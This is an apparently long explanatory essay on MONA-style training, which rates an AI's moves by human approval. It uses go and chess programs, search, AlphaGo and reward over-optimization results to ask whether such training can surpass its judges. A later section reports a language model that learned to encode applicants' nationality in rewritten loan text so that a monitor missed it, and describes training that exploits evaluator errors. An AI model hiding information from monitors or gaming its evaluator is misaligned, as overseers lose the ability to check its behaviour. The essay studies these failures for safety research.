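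A change that improves a program's results against amateurs can worsen them against stronger players. A program that always chose the move with the best expected result against amateurs would always play the trap from the earlier example, which beats most amateurs but fails against a professional. Human opponents would also learn about the trap after losing to it a few times, and the value function would then no longer reflect how they play.

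One could fit the values to games between the amateur and a professional instead. But if the amateur wins only about one such game in fifteen, most positions will have values close to zero, and the differences between moves will be small and hard to measure. A simpler precaution is to keep the amateur value function and test the program against opponents of several strengths. A rating earned only against amateurs, or against programs that imitate them, could be much too high.

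### The ceiling with a frozen evaluator

If the evaluator is frozen while the program trains, the end point of MONA training in go is the greedy policy. More training games can bring the program closer to that policy, but once it gets there, they can't raise the evaluator's score any further.

The greedy policy is also easy to compute. With 250 legal moves a turn and 100 turns, scoring every legal move takes about 25,000 evaluations per game, and fewer in practice because the board fills up. Filan expected the go experiment to need a lot of computing power and suggested asking volunteers to donate it. But if the evaluator is frozen and scores positions without look-ahead, a student could measure the ceiling before doing any reinforcement learning. If the greedy policy is no stronger than the amateur, there would be little point in training a network to imitate it.

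This is a ceiling only on the evaluator's score, so a half-trained program might win more games than the greedy policy if it has not yet learned to play the moves that the evaluator overrates. But training cannot select for that result, and more training would move the program back towards the greedy policy.

Training becomes necessary when there are too many options to list. A program that writes research proposals can't score every possible proposal, so training has to find the ones that the evaluator rates highly. In go, a program can easily find the move its evaluator rates highest, so training would mainly save time by letting a network suggest a good move after one evaluation instead of 250. This difference matters when applying results from go to other tasks, where a program might fail because it never comes across the best option.

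### One greedy move in a human chess game

In simulations by Narayanan and colleagues, a program chose one move and a simulated human finished the game, which amounts to the first step of the proof. The simulations covered 100,000 chess positions at each of five rating levels from 800 to 2400. At every level, the move with the highest human value beat both Stockfish's choice and the move the human had played. When its move differs from Stockfish's, the program may choose a simple advantage over a larger one that requires ten precise moves. The simulated opponent always had the same rating as the player, so the result, like the theorem, covers only play against equals.

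The team also played complete games, in which the program intervened whenever its expected gain exceeded a set threshold. They played 2,560 games for each combination of threshold, rating level and method. At a threshold of zero, the program makes every move and becomes the greedy policy. Stockfish did better at every rating level when interventions were this frequent.

Narayanan and colleagues note that their theory does not show that the human value function is optimal when the program can intervene more than once. Theorem B.4 gives a weaker guarantee that, if the values were exact, the program could take over any number of moves and never do worse than the human would have done alone. One-step improvement supports the claim that the program is better than the human, but not that it is the best available adviser.

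The positions where the program intervened give some idea of where weak players lose value. When it made about 5% of the moves for 800-rated players, a badly exposed enemy king was about 19 percentage points more common in the positions where it intervened than in other positions. For 2400-rated players, king safety was not among the ten features that differed most. The researchers suggest that weak players need help to finish an attack, while strong players can already deliver checkmate. If so, much of the gain for weak players may come from moves they would immediately recognize as good.

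The trial with real players shows how large the errors in a value function can be. The researchers had picked positions with a predicted advantage of at least 20 percentage points over Stockfish's move, but no advantage appeared for the strongest players. These were seven players rated between 2000 and 2400, who each played ten games under each condition. With that many games, chance alone would typically shift the difference by about 8 points, so it is hard to explain the missing 20 points by chance.

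In these positions, the value function seems to have misjudged the difference between two moves by far more than half a percentage point. Searching for large predicted differences also finds large mistakes, so the errors here look worse than they usually are. But a greedy policy makes a similar selection every time it plays the move with the highest score.

### Is judging really easier than playing?

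Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, examined the idea behind MONA before it had that name and doubted it could produce a very capable system. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, he argues that the loss of ability is "potentially infinite", meaning that the resulting AI might be unable to do anything significant. He expects today's systems to lose little ability or even gain some, and the loss to become severe only for much more capable systems. His argument assumes that those systems will learn somewhat like human brains, and he warns that it may not apply to language models.

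Byrnes imagines an AI that is designing an airplane and proposes to email a bolt supplier about the temperature at which the factory tempers its steel. The idea may be excellent, but an auditor who hasn't followed the design can't tell. Training rewards whatever looks best, so the auditor has to be able to pick out the one useful proposal from a thousand or a million similar ones, not just see that it is reasonable. Byrnes expects the project to go worse than if the auditor had done it herself, unless each audit involves repeating much of the work.

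This does not contradict Theorem B.4, which guarantees that the program does at least as well as the expert if the approval equals the expert's true chance of success after taking over from the program. Byrnes's auditor doesn't know enough about the project to estimate that chance. The disagreement is therefore about how close real approval comes to the true values, which the theorem does not cover.

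Go avoids much of this problem. The evaluator can see the whole board and, apart from a few rules about repetition, doesn't need to know how the game reached the current position, so it doesn't have to ask a supplier for missing facts. Byrnes also argues that an auditor can't tell whether an AI needs the information it asks for, but this problem doesn't arise in go either. Success in go therefore wouldn't refute his argument about airplanes, though failure would strengthen it, because go is one of the easiest places for approval to work.

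His remaining objection, that good moves are lost when the evaluator can't understand them, does apply to go. His example is AlphaGo's unexpected Move 37 in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. He thinks careful audits with help from AI would reduce this loss but not remove it.

Lindner answers that people can recognize better work than they can produce, so training an AI on people's approval of its actions should take it further than training it to imitate theirs. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI researcher Leike likewise says that in sport it is much easier to judge who is playing well than to play well. Otherwise, he argues, nobody would know which athletes were good enough to be professionals. He adds that there are exceptions.

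The comparison with sport is weaker than it looks, because spectators can see the score and learn over a season who wins, whereas MONA's evaluator has to rate each move without seeing what it led to. Lindner's experience with students' research proposals is a closer comparison, since he judges a proposal before anyone has carried it out. But he can recognize an excellent proposal without correctly ranking it against every other proposal the student might have written.

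The greedy policy depends on such a ranking. In the example with three moves, it plays C only if the evaluator scores C above A. If the evaluator thinks C is good but slightly prefers A, the program will never play C. Filan described a similar reaction to Move 37. The commentators didn't dismiss it as a blunder, but they didn't see why it should be the best move. That degree of recognition would not be enough to make a greedy program play the move.

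Before building a program, researchers could test whether amateurs judge moves better than they play. An amateur would rate the legal moves in positions from their own games, and the researchers would use a much stronger program such as KataGo to compare the top-rated move with the one the amateur played. At ten seconds a move, the amateur could rate all 250 moves in only about eleven positions in an eight-hour day. Rating only the 20 most plausible moves would allow 144 positions, though the shortlist would have to include moves that amateurs rarely consider. If the top-rated moves were no better on average than the moves played, a program trained on this amateur's ratings would gain little from them.

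## Searching deeper and refitting the evaluator

A greedy policy rates only the positions directly after its own move. A program with the same frozen evaluator can play much better if it searches deeper, working through the opponent's replies, its own answers, and so on, then rating the positions at the end. Programs that searched like this, with evaluations written by people or fitted to human games, were the first to beat top professionals at chess and shogi. A program can also retrain its evaluator on what the search finds, and the evaluator then gradually stops being a model of human judgement.

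### Looking ahead with minimax

*Minimax* search lists the possible lines of play up to a fixed depth, rates the last position in each line and works backwards. It takes the highest value where the program moves and the lowest where the opponent moves, because the opponent will choose what is worst for the program.

The trap from the earlier example shows how this can overturn an evaluator's first verdict. The amateur value function rates the trap at 0.72 and the solid move at 0.60, so a greedy policy sets the trap. A program that also examines the opponent's reply gets these numbers:

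| Program's move | Value before the reply | Values after each reply | Lowest value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trap | 0.72 | 0.90 (falls in), 0.30 (refutes it) | 0.30 |
| Solid move | 0.60 | 0.63, 0.57 | 0.57 |

The program now plays the solid move, even though nobody has corrected the evaluator, which always rated the position after the refutation at 0.30. The first rating was high because most amateurs miss the refutation, but minimax assumes that the opponent will find it.

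Full search quickly takes too much computation. Looking four moves ahead in go, with 250 legal moves each time, means rating 3.9 billion positions. *Alpha-beta pruning* avoids much of this work without changing the answer. Once the program has calculated that the solid move is worth at least 0.57, it can reject the trap after finding one reply that holds it to 0.30, without checking the others. If the program examines the best moves first, it needs to rate only about 125,000 positions.

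### Monte Carlo tree search

Modern go programs use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which spends its effort unevenly. It builds a tree of positions through repeated simulations. In each simulation, the program walks down the tree from the current position, always taking the move with the highest

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q is the average value, for the player who is choosing, of the simulations that have gone through the move so far. P is the probability that a policy gives the move, N(s) counts the visits to the position, and N(s, a) counts how many of those visits tried this move. The second term is a bonus for plausible moves that the search has rarely tried, and c sets its size. When the walk reaches a new position, the program evaluates it and updates the averages along the path. After the last simulation, the program usually plays the most visited move.

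Suppose the policy imitates amateurs, so it gives a 70% probability to the reply that falls into the trap and 30% to the refutation. If the first ten simulations after the trap split in those proportions, the trap's average value is 0.72. The search then finds that the refutation is better for the opponent and visits it more often. Once 90 of 100 simulations have gone to the refutation, the average is 0.36, and the program prefers the solid move.

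A human policy makes this search efficient, but it also passes on human blind spots. A reply with a probability of 0.1% starts with a bonus 300 times smaller than the refutation's, so a short search may never try it. Silver and colleagues note that the search would still find the best move eventually if it had unlimited simulations, which no real program has.

### When deeper search can hurt

Reinforcement learning has a standard guarantee for looking ahead. Suppose that every value is within e of its value under perfect play, that the program knows the rules exactly and that it searches all lines h moves deep. If rewards shrink by a factor γ with each move of delay, then

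loss compared with perfect play ≤ 2γ^h · e / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and e = 0.05, the possible loss falls from 0.90 at a depth of one move to 0.35 at ten and 0.12 at twenty. The improvement comes entirely from the discount, which makes the evaluator's errors matter less the further ahead they are.

Go has no discount, because a win counts the same after 100 moves as after 200, and with γ = 1 the formula divides by zero. One can repeat the argument without a discount, but then an error of e at the end of a line can reach the top of the tree at full size, so the program may still lose up to 2e on each of its moves until the search reaches the end of the game. In a game of 200 moves, searching twenty moves deep makes only the program's last ten moves safe. Human estimates also have large errors, because under perfect play every go position is either won or lost, and even an honest estimate of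 0.60 is off by at least 0.40. The theorem therefore doesn't show that search on a human evaluator will help in go.

Around 1980, the computer scientist Dana Nau showed that in some games, deeper minimax search can lead to worse moves, an effect he called *pathology*. In one of his games, players take turns splitting a board of randomly filled squares and discarding part of it until one square remains.

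A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose every position has two moves, neighbouring positions are independent, and the evaluator labels a win as a loss, or the reverse, 10% of the time. If both moves lose, a one-move search gets the position right only when the evaluator is right about both, so it is wrong 19% of the time. It is wrong 9% of the time if one move wins and 1% if both do. Averaged over the mix of positions that such a game settles into, the error rate rises from 10% without search to about 12% at a depth of one move and 14% at two.

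Nau found that the pathology disappeared in a similar game where neighbouring positions had related values. Chess and go are more like that game, since a player who is well ahead usually stays ahead after most sensible moves. In other tasks, looking further ahead can still be worse. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which a program that considers only its immediate reward gets a total reward of 91, while one that considers two steps gets −91.

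Search on a human evaluator can also favor positions that the evaluator overrates. Whether the benefit outweighs these problems depends on the game, so the best evidence comes from existing programs.

### Human knowledge and fast search

Chess programmers learned early that speed could make up for a crude evaluation. In a playoff for the 1980 computer world championship, the fast machine Belle beat Chaos, which used chess knowledge to search selectively. *Computer Chess and Search*, a 1991 survey, calls the result perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search more than compensates for an apparent lack of knowledge. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) recalls wanting to see what would happen if someone made a Belle-class machine a thousand times faster.

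That ambition led to Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ in 1997. It used 480 custom chips and examined about 200 million positions a second. In one position from the match, a smaller version searched every line about 12 moves deep, counting both players' moves, and the most forcing lines an estimated 30 to 40 moves deep.

Deep Blue's evaluation was a sum of values for about 8,000 patterns, such as a rook on a file with no enemy pawn. People chose the patterns and set most of the values by hand. Tesauro used comparison training on expert games to adjust some of the values for king safety. Speed alone had not been enough to beat Kasparov in 1996, and afterwards the team worked mainly on the evaluation and left the code that coordinated the search across the chips largely unchanged.

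Deep Blue is therefore the clearest case of search helping mostly human judgement beat the best human player. The match lasted only six games and Deep Blue won by one point, so the result doesn't show how much stronger it was than Kasparov.

The chess engine Stockfish went much further with an evaluation that people wrote by hand until 2020, when its developers added a neural network. In 2014 it beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's top players, 3–1, even though he had help from an older engine in two games and an extra pawn in the other two. Its programmers wrote terms for things that chess players care about, such as mobility, pawn structure and the safety of the king. But they tested changes by having the old and new versions play each other, often for tens of thousands of games, and generally kept a change meant to add strength only if the new version scored better. They also used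 game results to automatically adjust how much many of the terms counted.

Kunihito Hoki based the weights in Bonanza, his program for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, on human choices. Bonanza won the computer shogi world championship in 2006 and lost a close game to the professional title-holder Akira Watanabe the next year. In a 2014 paper, Hoki and Tomoyuki Kaneko described how they fitted more than forty million weights to the moves in expert game records. Most of the weights were for simple arrangements of pieces, such as the positions of a king and two other pieces, so the programmers did not have to decide which arrangements were good.

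Bonanza's evaluation was fitted to human choices by comparison training that includes search. For each recorded position, the program searches the expert's move and the alternatives, then compares the positions they lead to under best play. A professional may choose a move because of what happens five moves later, so this method credits the later position instead of the one directly after the move.

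In 2013, GPS Shogi, a program from Kaneko's group that used similar training, beat Hiroyuki Miura, one of the ten or so professionals in the top league. Ponanza beat the reigning champion, Amahiko Sato, in 2017, but it is weaker evidence of what training on human judgement can achieve, because its developer had by then retrained its evaluation on the program's own deeper searches.

| Program | Source of the concepts | Source of the weights | Best result against humans |
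| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep Blue | Chess experts and programmers | Mostly human settings | Beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Stockfish before 2020 | Programmers | Largely results of test games | Beat a top player at odds in 2014 |
| Bonanza and GPS Shogi | Mostly simple arrangements of pieces | Experts' choices of moves | Beat a top-league professional in 2013 |

Silver and colleagues report that depth-first minimax search with alpha-beta pruning had produced superhuman play in chess, checkers and othello but was ineffective in go. GnuGo, which used the best search methods from before Monte Carlo tree search, ranked at 5 kyu on the KGS server, well below a 1-dan amateur. The strongest go programs before AlphaGo reached 6 dan by playing simulated games to the end and counting the wins. A ten-move search in chess often ends in a captured piece or a checkmate, which even a crude evaluator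 can rate, whereas the effect of a go move may take 100 moves to appear. Deep Blue's success is therefore poor evidence that adding search to an amateur's go evaluator would produce superhuman play.

### Adding search to programs that imitate people

Jacob and colleagues tested search on networks trained only on human games. They used three of the Maia networks for chess, and for go they trained a network on about 73,000 professional games played between 1900 and 2014. In both games, the network supplied the move probabilities and values for Monte Carlo tree search, with only 50 simulations per search.

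They then played 1,000 games between the searching and non-searching versions at each setting of c. At some settings the searching version won over 90% of the games, a lead of more than 380 Elo points. But both versions chose moves at random in proportion to their probabilities, so some of the lead may come from avoiding blunders that the network would avoid without search at low temperature.

Search also made the networks better at predicting human moves. It raised the accuracy of the strongest Maia network from 53.2% to 54.3%, and that of the go network from 57.8% to 58.5%. The weakest Maia network gained only 0.2 points, as one would expect if weak players calculate less. When Jacob and colleagues reduced c to 0.5, which let the values override the human probabilities more often, the predictions became worse than without search.

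The team did not measure strength against people, but they infer that a well-tuned search would help the strongest Maia network catch up with the players it imitates. The experiment is good evidence that search can restore much of the strength lost in imitation, but not that the network with search surpasses the experts.

AlphaGo provides more direct evidence about go. Silver and colleagues rated versions of the program with different parts switched off, at five seconds a move on one machine:

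| Version of AlphaGo | Elo |
| --- | --- |
| Policy that imitates human moves, no search | 1517 |
| The same policy with search and the value network | 2177 |
| The same policy with search and rollouts | 2416 |
| The same policy with search, value network and rollouts | 2890 |

In a *rollout*, a fast policy plays a position to the end and the program records who wins. AlphaGo's rollout policy chose a move in two millionths of a second. It had also learned from human games, though it predicted only 24% of human moves. The version rated at 2416 therefore got all its knowledge of good moves from people, and it scored finished games by the rules. Search with rollouts added 899 points to its rating, or nearly four amateur ranks.

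This version had learned from players ranked 6 to 9 dan on KGS. Crazy Stone, a 6-dan program on the same server, was rated 1929 in the tournament. By that measure, the policy alone played at about 4 dan, below all of those players, and search with rollouts raised it to about 8 dan, within their range. With search, it would still have won only about one game in eighteen against Fan Hui, who was rated 2908. The comparison with KGS ranks is loose because the rated version of Crazy Stone may not have been the one that earned the 6-dan rank, but it suggests that imitation plus search, on this hardware, roughly matched strong amateurs.

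The value network added 474 points on top of this, and those points came from self-play rather than human judgement. After failing to fit the network to the results of human games, Silver and colleagues improved the human-trained policy by having it play earlier versions of itself until it won over 80% of games against the original. They then trained the final value network on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the improved policy finished against itself.

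In AlphaGo, a value network trained on games by the policy improved through self-play worked better than one trained on games by the human-imitating policy. But the human-imitating policy was still the better guide to which moves to search. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while training on results concentrates on the single best one.

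### Refitting the value function

Search with a frozen evaluator improves the program's moves, but the results of those moves don't change the evaluator. In the earlier example, the evaluator gave move D only 0.45 because experts did not know how to follow it up, although a much stronger player would win 70% of games after it. Suppose a searching program can follow it up a little better and wins 52%. Retraining the evaluator on the program's games then raises D's value to about 0.52. The program searches again with the better values, wins perhaps 60% of games after D, and chooses it over C, which was worth 0.58. This can only happen if the program sometimes plays D while D's value is still low.

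Refitting can remove human judgement even if nobody trains the value function directly on who won. Suppose the program repeatedly replaces each position's value with the result of a four-move search. After one round, the values include four moves of look-ahead, so a four-move search on them is equivalent to an eight-move search on the original values. After 50 rounds, the values include 200 moves of look-ahead, enough to reach the end of a typical game. If the search scores finished games by the rules, real wins and losses spread backwards from the end and replace the human estimates, so the program can become better than its human judges. A real network makes errors in each round, so the process is less tidy.

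Backgammon gave an early demonstration. Tesauro's Neurogammon, which learned from experts' rankings of moves, won a computer tournament in 1989 but remained well below the best humans. His next program, TD-Gammon, learned by playing against itself. After each move, training shifted its estimate of the previous position towards its estimate of the new one, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. A version that knew little more than the rules played about as well as Neurogammon. When Tesauro added the features he had designed for Neurogammon, TD-Gammon became much stronger. After 1.5 million practice games, a later version lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by only one point over 40 games.

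The comparison is unusually informative because the same researcher built both programs for the same game. Human-designed features helped both, but learning from results made TD-Gammon stronger than the program trained on expert rankings. With some opening rolls, experts used to expose a piece to try to gain an important point. TD-Gammon usually moved one of its rearmost pieces instead, and many experts adopted the idea. The method may work better in backgammon than in other games, because the dice lead the program into varied positions that it might otherwise never reach.

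Play-outs can improve a learned evaluator further. Galperin's backgammon method beat the plain evaluator 75% of the time, a gain of about 190 Elo points without retraining.

In 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, combined search and refitting in AlphaGo Zero. It used one network for both move probabilities and values, and started from random play. For each move, it ran 1,600 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search, and then chose in proportion to how often the search had visited each option. Training then minimized

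loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + a penalty for large weights

where z is the game's result, v the network's value, π(a) the share of the search that went to move a, and p(a) the network's own probability for that move. The first term fits the values to real results. The second makes the network's first choice resemble what it would choose after a search. The next search then begins with better suggestions and better values.

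To compare self-play with learning from human data, the team trained a second network of the same design to predict expert moves from the KGS Go server. The human-trained player was stronger at the start and always predicted human moves better, but AlphaGo Zero defeated it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero took 36 hours to overtake AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, so the human-trained player was probably weaker than AlphaGo Lee. Learning from game results overtook learning from human moves, but the comparison doesn't show whether a human-trained network with search could beat a professional.

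A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, rated 5185 with search and 3055 without. AlphaGo Master, which used the same basic algorithm with human data and human-designed features, rated 4858. Master had already beaten top professionals 60–0 online. A human starting point therefore doesn't hold a program at human level if later training uses game results, but continuing to use human judgement as the target does.

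AlphaGo Zero also shows how refitting finds moves that experts would not choose. During training, it discovered several standard corner sequences that professionals use, but later chose previously unknown variations over them. Yet it was slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, so it did not simply learn what humans know and then add to it.

In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own*, the computer scientist Satinder Singh, who was not involved in the work, says that a program imitating humans can at best learn to imitate them. This is slightly too strong, since the chess networks outplayed the weak players they copied. But he also says that imitation will miss some new insights altogether, which fits AlphaGo Zero's openings well.

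### Thinking longer as a form of training

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, saw AlphaGo Zero as a model for training systems without rewarding them for outcomes. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano (2017) describes the search as producing a stronger policy by calling a weak policy many times, a step he calls *capability amplification*. Training then teaches the weak policy to make the stronger policy's decisions directly, and the cycle repeats until further search no longer changes the answer.

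Christiano's proposal also allows amplification steps other than game search. A question-answering system could divide a hard question into parts, answer each one and combine the answers. It would then be trained to produce the combined answer in one step. Christiano thinks letting a well-meaning system think longer might keep it aligned with what people want, but searching for ways to achieve a simple goal in the real world would not.

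In the go experiment, an amateur could study a position with many copies of a network that imitates their judgement. One copy would examine an invasion, another a defensive move, and the amateur would weigh their reports before rating the options. The experimenter would train the network on these ratings and use it in the next round. The evaluator would improve, but only through reasoning that the amateur accepted.

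A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that a simulated game of go always has a winner, even if both players move at random, so AlphaGo Zero's search has a source of correction that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. A group of copies discussing a research plan has no such check, and may become more confident in a shared mistake. Another commenter replied that amplification also has a base case, because it eventually reaches questions simple enough to answer without help. That limits the problem only if people answer those simple questions correctly.

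In Go, the two kinds of correction are hard to separate. If the amateur and the copies follow a line to the end, they can count the board and see who won, so with enough patience they would be judging by searching through real results. This works because the rules are exact, so an imagined stone has the same effect as a real one. Someone judging a research proposal or an airplane design cannot simulate the outcome exactly, and the result they imagine may be wrong for reasons nobody has thought of.

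### Six ways to construct approval

For MONA, then, what matters is how much of the real outcome enters the evaluator's rating. The full ranking by Farquhar and colleagues has six constructions, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| Construction | What it means in go | Real outcome in the rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted outcome with the overseer's policy | The amateur asks, "Would I win from here?" | None |
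| Overseer's prediction of the action's value | The amateur asks whether the program would win, without seeing it continue | None |
| A more powerful predictor | A professional, research team or prediction market makes the forecast | None directly |
| Simulated outcome with the overseer's policy | The amateur plays the game to the end | The result under amateur play |
| Simulated outcome with the AI's policy | The program plays to the end in a simulator | The result under the program's own play |
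| Recreated reinforcement learning | The evaluator uses the result of the actual game | All of it |

The paper describes the second construction as likely to be the right choice in many cases and uses it in its main experiments. Under the first construction, the amateur should reject D even if they suspect that a better player could win with it.

The third construction needs care in go. KataGo would be a convenient stronger predictor, but its ordinary network learned from the results of its own games. Its approval would not include the outcome of the game in progress, but would reflect the results of millions of earlier ones. If a program surpassed an amateur with this help, we would learn little about the amateur's judgement. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that a powerful predictor may forecast a high reward without showing that the system will earn it by cheating.

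They also tested what happens when approval comes from simulated outcomes. A language model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hint at nationality. It might describe the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and a monitor for mentions of nationality did not detect this.

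MONA prevented the hints when another language model rated the rewritten text. The team then had a frozen model make the loan decision and used the result as the rating. The hints returned, because the model in training could learn what influenced the frozen one. MONA had removed the trained model's incentive to cooperate with its own later decisions, but not with another model's.

Go has no equivalent of the hidden nationality, but a similar effect could occur if a simulated amateur finishes each game. The program might learn to reach positions that this amateur handles well, or that the simulated opponent handles badly. Its results in the simulator would improve, but it would be no stronger against anyone else.

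In go, the fifth construction offers almost no separation from outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues say that an imperfect simulator at least prevents a system from exploiting features of the real world that the simulator leaves out. A go simulator leaves nothing out, so playing simulated games to the end gives the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning.

There is also a way to move gradually between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning. Training can count the real rewards for the next M steps and then add the overseer's approval of the position that follows:

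choose a to maximize E[ sum of rewards over the next M steps ] + r_A(position reached)

Early in a go game, this trains the program to reach a position M moves ahead that the evaluator scores highly, which is close to what a search of that depth would do. Near the end, the final result falls within those M moves, so the evaluator's score no longer matters.

In Camera Dropbox, the box-pushing puzzle, Farquhar and colleagues found that the shortest horizon was enough when the approval was accurate. When they added noise to the approval, the program needed to look further ahead to do well, but it cheated again if the horizon was too long. An amateur's go ratings are noisy, so some look-ahead would probably help.

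Farquhar and colleagues left mapping the trade-off in a realistic setting to future work. The performance side would be easy to measure in Go. An experimenter could keep one amateur evaluator frozen, let the program look 0, 2, 10 or 50 moves ahead, and measure its strength at each depth in games against independent opponents. Recording how often the search reached a finished game would help show how much of any improvement came from the amateur's ratings and how much from the rules.

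## How training exploits the evaluator's errors

Suppose a move wins 30% of games, but a frozen evaluator scores it at 65%. The evaluator scores every other move correctly, and the best of them wins 60%. A greedy policy picks the move with the highest score, so it plays the overrated move and halves its chance of winning. A network trained on the evaluator's scores learns to play the same move. The evaluator isn't updated after a loss, so both repeat the mistake whenever the position comes up.

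Underrating a good move usually does much less harm than overrating a bad one. If the evaluator scores the 0.60 move at 0.25, the program plays the second-best move, which may be worth 0.58. The harm is serious only when no other move is nearly as good. But an overrated bad move does harm whenever its score is the highest, and with about 250 legal moves a turn, this has many chances to happen.

### Why the highest score is usually too high

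If all 250 moves in a position are worth exactly 0.50, and the evaluator's errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest score will be about 0.64 on average. With only 20 moves, it would be about 0.59. The evaluator does not overrate moves on average, but the program picks a move because its score is high, and a high score is more likely to contain a positive error. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the winning bidder at an auction is often the one who overestimated the prize most.

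Unfamiliar moves make the problem worse, because the evaluator has seen few examples of them and tends to make larger errors on them. Suppose the evaluator's typical error is 0.02 for 240 familiar moves and 0.15 for ten unfamiliar ones, and every move is still worth 0.50. The highest score will be about 0.56 among the familiar moves and about 0.73 among the unfamiliar ones. The program will play one of the ten unfamiliar moves about 99% of the time.

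Each of these moves can also lead to an even less familiar position. Lindner told Filan about a similar drift. Over a long task, an agent can reach situations that people don't understand at all, where they may trust the numerical reward more than their own understanding.

One remedy is to pull uncertain scores towards the average. If moves in this kind of position are typically worth 0.50, give or take 0.05, the best estimate of a move's value is

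estimate = 0.50 + w · (score − 0.50), where w = 0.05² / (0.05² + error²)

A familiar move with a score of 0.60 and a typical error of 0.02 gets an estimate of 0.586. An unfamiliar move with a score of 0.65 and a typical error of 0.15 gets 0.515, so the program now ranks the familiar move higher.

The program is supposed to find moves no expert would choose, but this remedy penalizes those moves too, because they are unfamiliar. If the unfamiliar move really is worth 0.65, the correction still lowers its score to 0.515. The correction can't distinguish a brilliant move from an overrated one without more information, such as the result of a play-out.

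### How much a noisy judge can gain

A simple model shows how much quality a program gains by picking the highest score. Suppose that the true quality Q of each candidate is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which measures its spread. The evaluator's score is normally distributed too, and has a correlation of ρ with quality. If Z is the score rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then

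Q = μ + ρσZ + remainder

where the remainder has an average of zero and is independent of the score. Choosing the candidate with the highest Z therefore gives no information about its remainder. On average, the choice among n candidates gives

E[Q of the chosen candidate] = μ + ρσ · m(n)

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n independent standard normal numbers. The gains over a random choice, in standard deviations of quality, are:

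| Candidates | Perfect judge (ρ = 1) | Noisy judge (ρ = 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 250 | 2.82 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

The noisy judge gets half the perfect judge's gain, however many candidates there are. Adding candidates is an inefficient way to make up for poor judgement, since the noisy judge needs almost 600 of them to match a perfect judge choosing from ten.

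The scores greatly exaggerate the gain. If each score is the true quality plus an independent error, a correlation of 0.5 between score and quality means that the errors have about 1.7 times the spread of the qualities. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates then has a score about 5.0 standard deviations of quality above average, but its quality is only 1.25 standard deviations above average, so three quarters of its apparent advantage is error.

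In this model, however, the average quality of the chosen candidate keeps rising as n grows, although ever more slowly. If a program's play gets worse as training continues, one of the model's assumptions must be wrong. Go certainly doesn't match the model exactly, since most legal moves are bad and only a few are good.

### Rare but enormous errors

Under a normal distribution, an error five times the typical size or more, in the direction of overrating, occurs about once in 3.5 million cases. A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme errors far more often. Suppose that one candidate in 100 gets a wildly inflated score that has nothing to do with its quality. The inflated scores vary so much in size that the largest one always wins. Without any inflated scores, the judge has the same correlation of 0.5 as before. The average gain is then the normal gain multiplied by the chance that no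 candidate has an inflated score:

| Candidates | Chance of no inflated score | Average gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90% | 0.70 |
| 25 | 78% | 0.76 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.46 |
| 250 | 8% | 0.11 |

When the program chooses among ten candidate moves, it mostly benefits from the evaluator's good judgement, but with 250 it mostly finds the evaluator's worst errors. Its choice is then little better than a random legal move, which in go is usually a blunder.

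Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso proved a more general version in 2024. They studied training that maximizes a learned reward while penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point. If the reward's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty lets the best policy reach arbitrarily high true quality. But if the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the starting policy, and the penalty doesn't prevent this. In the language reward models they examined, which are networks fitted to preferences, the errors looked light-tailed.

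A winning probability lies between 0 and 1, so errors in estimating it can't be heavy-tailed in the mathematical sense. But good go moves often differ by only a percentage point or two, so an evaluator that occasionally gives 0.65 to a move worth 0.30 makes an error many times larger than the differences the program has to judge. When a program chooses among 250 moves, such errors can have much the same effect as heavy-tailed ones.

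### Over-optimization curves

The best-known measurements of this effect come from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one reward model as a "gold standard" in place of human judges, so that they had a known true quality to compare with the evaluator's score. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's preference labels, optimized a language model's answers against a proxy, and scored those answers with the gold model. Over-optimization begins when the gold score starts to fall while the proxy's score is still rising.

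They tested two methods. *Best-of-n* generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, much as a greedy go policy keeps the highest-rated move. Reinforcement learning changes the model so that it produces high-scoring answers itself. For both methods, they measured how far the new policy π had moved from the original policy π₀, using the *KL divergence*:

KL = Σ π(a) · log( π(a) / π₀(a) )

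Suppose π₀ imitates human go players. If a program always plays a move that π₀ gives a 70% probability, its divergence from π₀ in that position is 0.36. If π₀ gives the move a 1% probability, the divergence is 4.6, so surprising moves add a lot of divergence. The conventional formula for the divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 for n = 100.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score's gain closely followed these curves:

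best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method, the proxy's size and its training data. Setting each slope to zero gives the peak:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
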